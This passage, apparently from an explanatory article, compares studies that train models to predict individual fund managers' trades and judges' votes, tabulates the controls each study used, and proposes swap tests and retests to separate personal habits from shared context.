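The trades that the models failed to predict may be among the most valuable. The least predictable fifth of funds beat similar funds by 0.36% over the following four quarters, while the most predictable fifth trailed them by 0.42%. Within funds, stocks whose trades the model predicted wrongly returned 7.98% a year, against 7.07% for the others. Cohen and colleagues see this as a sign that skilled managers are harder to copy, but Reuter doubts that unpredictable trades necessarily reflect more effort or skill. If Cohen and colleagues are right, a model that copies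 only the predictable trades would perform worse than the manager. Goldberg's formulas, by contrast, diagnosed patients better than most of the psychologists they imitated.

### Which controls the studies used

The five studies differ widely in what they can rule out. Only the French study has both a baseline built from colleagues and a full swap test, but it didn't reserve the latest rulings for testing.

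| Study | Main baseline | Swap test | Tested on later decisions | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Judge Variable* | Model trained on other judges | Yes | No | No |
| Stiglitz | Always reverse | No | Yes | No |
| Zheng and colleagues | Same model without a profile | Partly, between opposing justices | Yes | No |
| Mahari and Lera | Guessing | No | Yes, later than the citations | No |
| Cohen and colleagues | The fund's most common action | No | Yes | No |

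None of the five studies includes a retest, in which the same person faces the same decisions again. The fund models miss 29% of trades, for instance, but nobody knows how many of those trades the same manager would make again in the same circumstances.

Some of the missing controls would be easy to add. A tester could divide the French rulings again by family and by date. For the Supreme Court, a tester could use Stiglitz's model to predict Justice Jackson's votes, compare the predictions with Justice Sotomayor's actual votes, and then do the reverse. Both justices are liberals, so if the model captured only their shared politics, its predictions for each justice would match her own votes no better than the other's.

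Fund managers sometimes change jobs, which allows a particularly useful swap test. A tester could train one model on a manager's trades at the old fund and another on the new fund's trades before the manager arrived, then see which better predicts the manager's trades at the new fund. If the first model does, the habits moved with the manager, but if the second does, they probably belonged to the fund.

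A retest is harder to arrange, because a manager can't face the same market twice. The tester would have to make up portfolios and market conditions, ask the manager what to buy and sell, and present some of the same situations again a few months later. Comparing the two sets of answers would estimate the manager's self-consistency, though only for decisions with no money at stake.
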